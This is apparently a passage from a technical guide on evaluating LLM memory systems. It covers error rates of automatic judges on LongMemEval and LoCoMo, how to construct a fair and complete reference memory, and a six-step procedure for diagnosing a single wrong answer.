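Automatic judges sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Three annotators checked every verdict by DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the tests for *LazyMem*. On LongMemEval, 34 of 1,300 verdicts (2.6%) were wrong, split almost evenly between the two kinds of error. On LoCoMo, 294 of 3,768 (7.8%) were wrong, and all but one of these rejected a correct answer. For example, the judge rejected "3 weddings" when the answer key was "3".

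Errors like these don't cancel out when you compare systems. Correcting the LoCoMo verdicts raised one system's score by 4 points and another's by 11, so an unchecked judge could easily create or hide a 3-point gain.

Other judges are too lenient. penfieldlabs wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every LoCoMo question, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 62.8% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but often accepted vague answers. A reader with poor evidence may well give vague answers, so a lenient judge could inflate the reader's score with the actual memory and make the repair look less useful than it is.

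Scoring by rule avoids much of this when answers have a fixed form. Xu and colleagues compare dates, times, names and sets as values, so a list of the right people counts as correct in any order. For open-ended answers, people should check a sample from each of the four cells, since the judge's error rate may differ between them.

### Keeping the reference memory fair

A reference memory should be correct without making the question easier in other ways. If the user asks how much a $450 flight leaves for hotels and food, the reference memory should give the budget as $1,500 excluding flights. It shouldn't state that the whole $1,500 is left, because the reader would then only have to copy the answer. It should also keep entries that could cause confusion, such as the Denver budget. Zhu and colleagues do this by returning competing values along with the right one, without marking which is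 right.

A reference memory that is much shorter than the real one gives the reader another advantage. In a 40-question test for *LazyMem*, Qwen3-32B scored 77.5% when it received only the messages marked as evidence, about 730 tokens on average. Adding all the surrounding messages raised the average input to about 30,000 tokens and lowered the score to 42.5%, although the evidence was still there. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the fall is wide, from 20.0 to 52.5 points. Adding only one to five messages did not detectably lower the score.

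This is why the team should edit the saved text rather than replace it with a few perfect sentences. As a check, the team can also reword some correct entries without changing their meaning. If accuracy rises, part of the gain comes from the new wording.

The reference memory also has to be complete. In the same test, leaving out one message marked as evidence lowered the score from 77.5% to 18.0%. A team that left out a record could therefore mistake its own omission for an error by the answering model. Even the messages a benchmark marks as evidence may not be the best input. On LongMemEval, the answering model scored 82% with those messages and 93% with text that Qwen3-32B had selected and condensed from a wider search.

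### Testing one live failure

For a single complaint, the team has no reference memory and usually no answer key. If it has kept the records described in the previous section, it can take these steps in order:

1. Confirm that the answer is wrong. The user may be able to give the correct Lisbon budget and say when it changed.
2. Run a grounding check against the exact text the reader received. If the answer fails, continue anyway, because the memory may also be wrong.
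3. Check whether the retrieved records, taken together, contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, look for the missing fact in the store to find out whether the search missed it.
4. Compare each record behind the answer with its source, then look for later messages that may have made the record out of date.
5. Correct only the faulty entry in the saved prompt, and run the original and corrected prompts five times each. If the original is wrong every time and the corrected one right every time, the entry almost certainly caused the error. If the correction made no difference, a split that clean in either direction would occur once in 126 tries. With three runs each, it would occur once in ten.
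6. If the corrected prompt still gives a wrong answer, try it with another reader. If that reader answers correctly, the original reader was also at fault. If it gives the same wrong answer, check the correction and the supposed right answer again.

If the source records no longer exist, the team can still remove the suspect entry and repeat the question, but they would need the user or another outside source to find out whether the entry was true.
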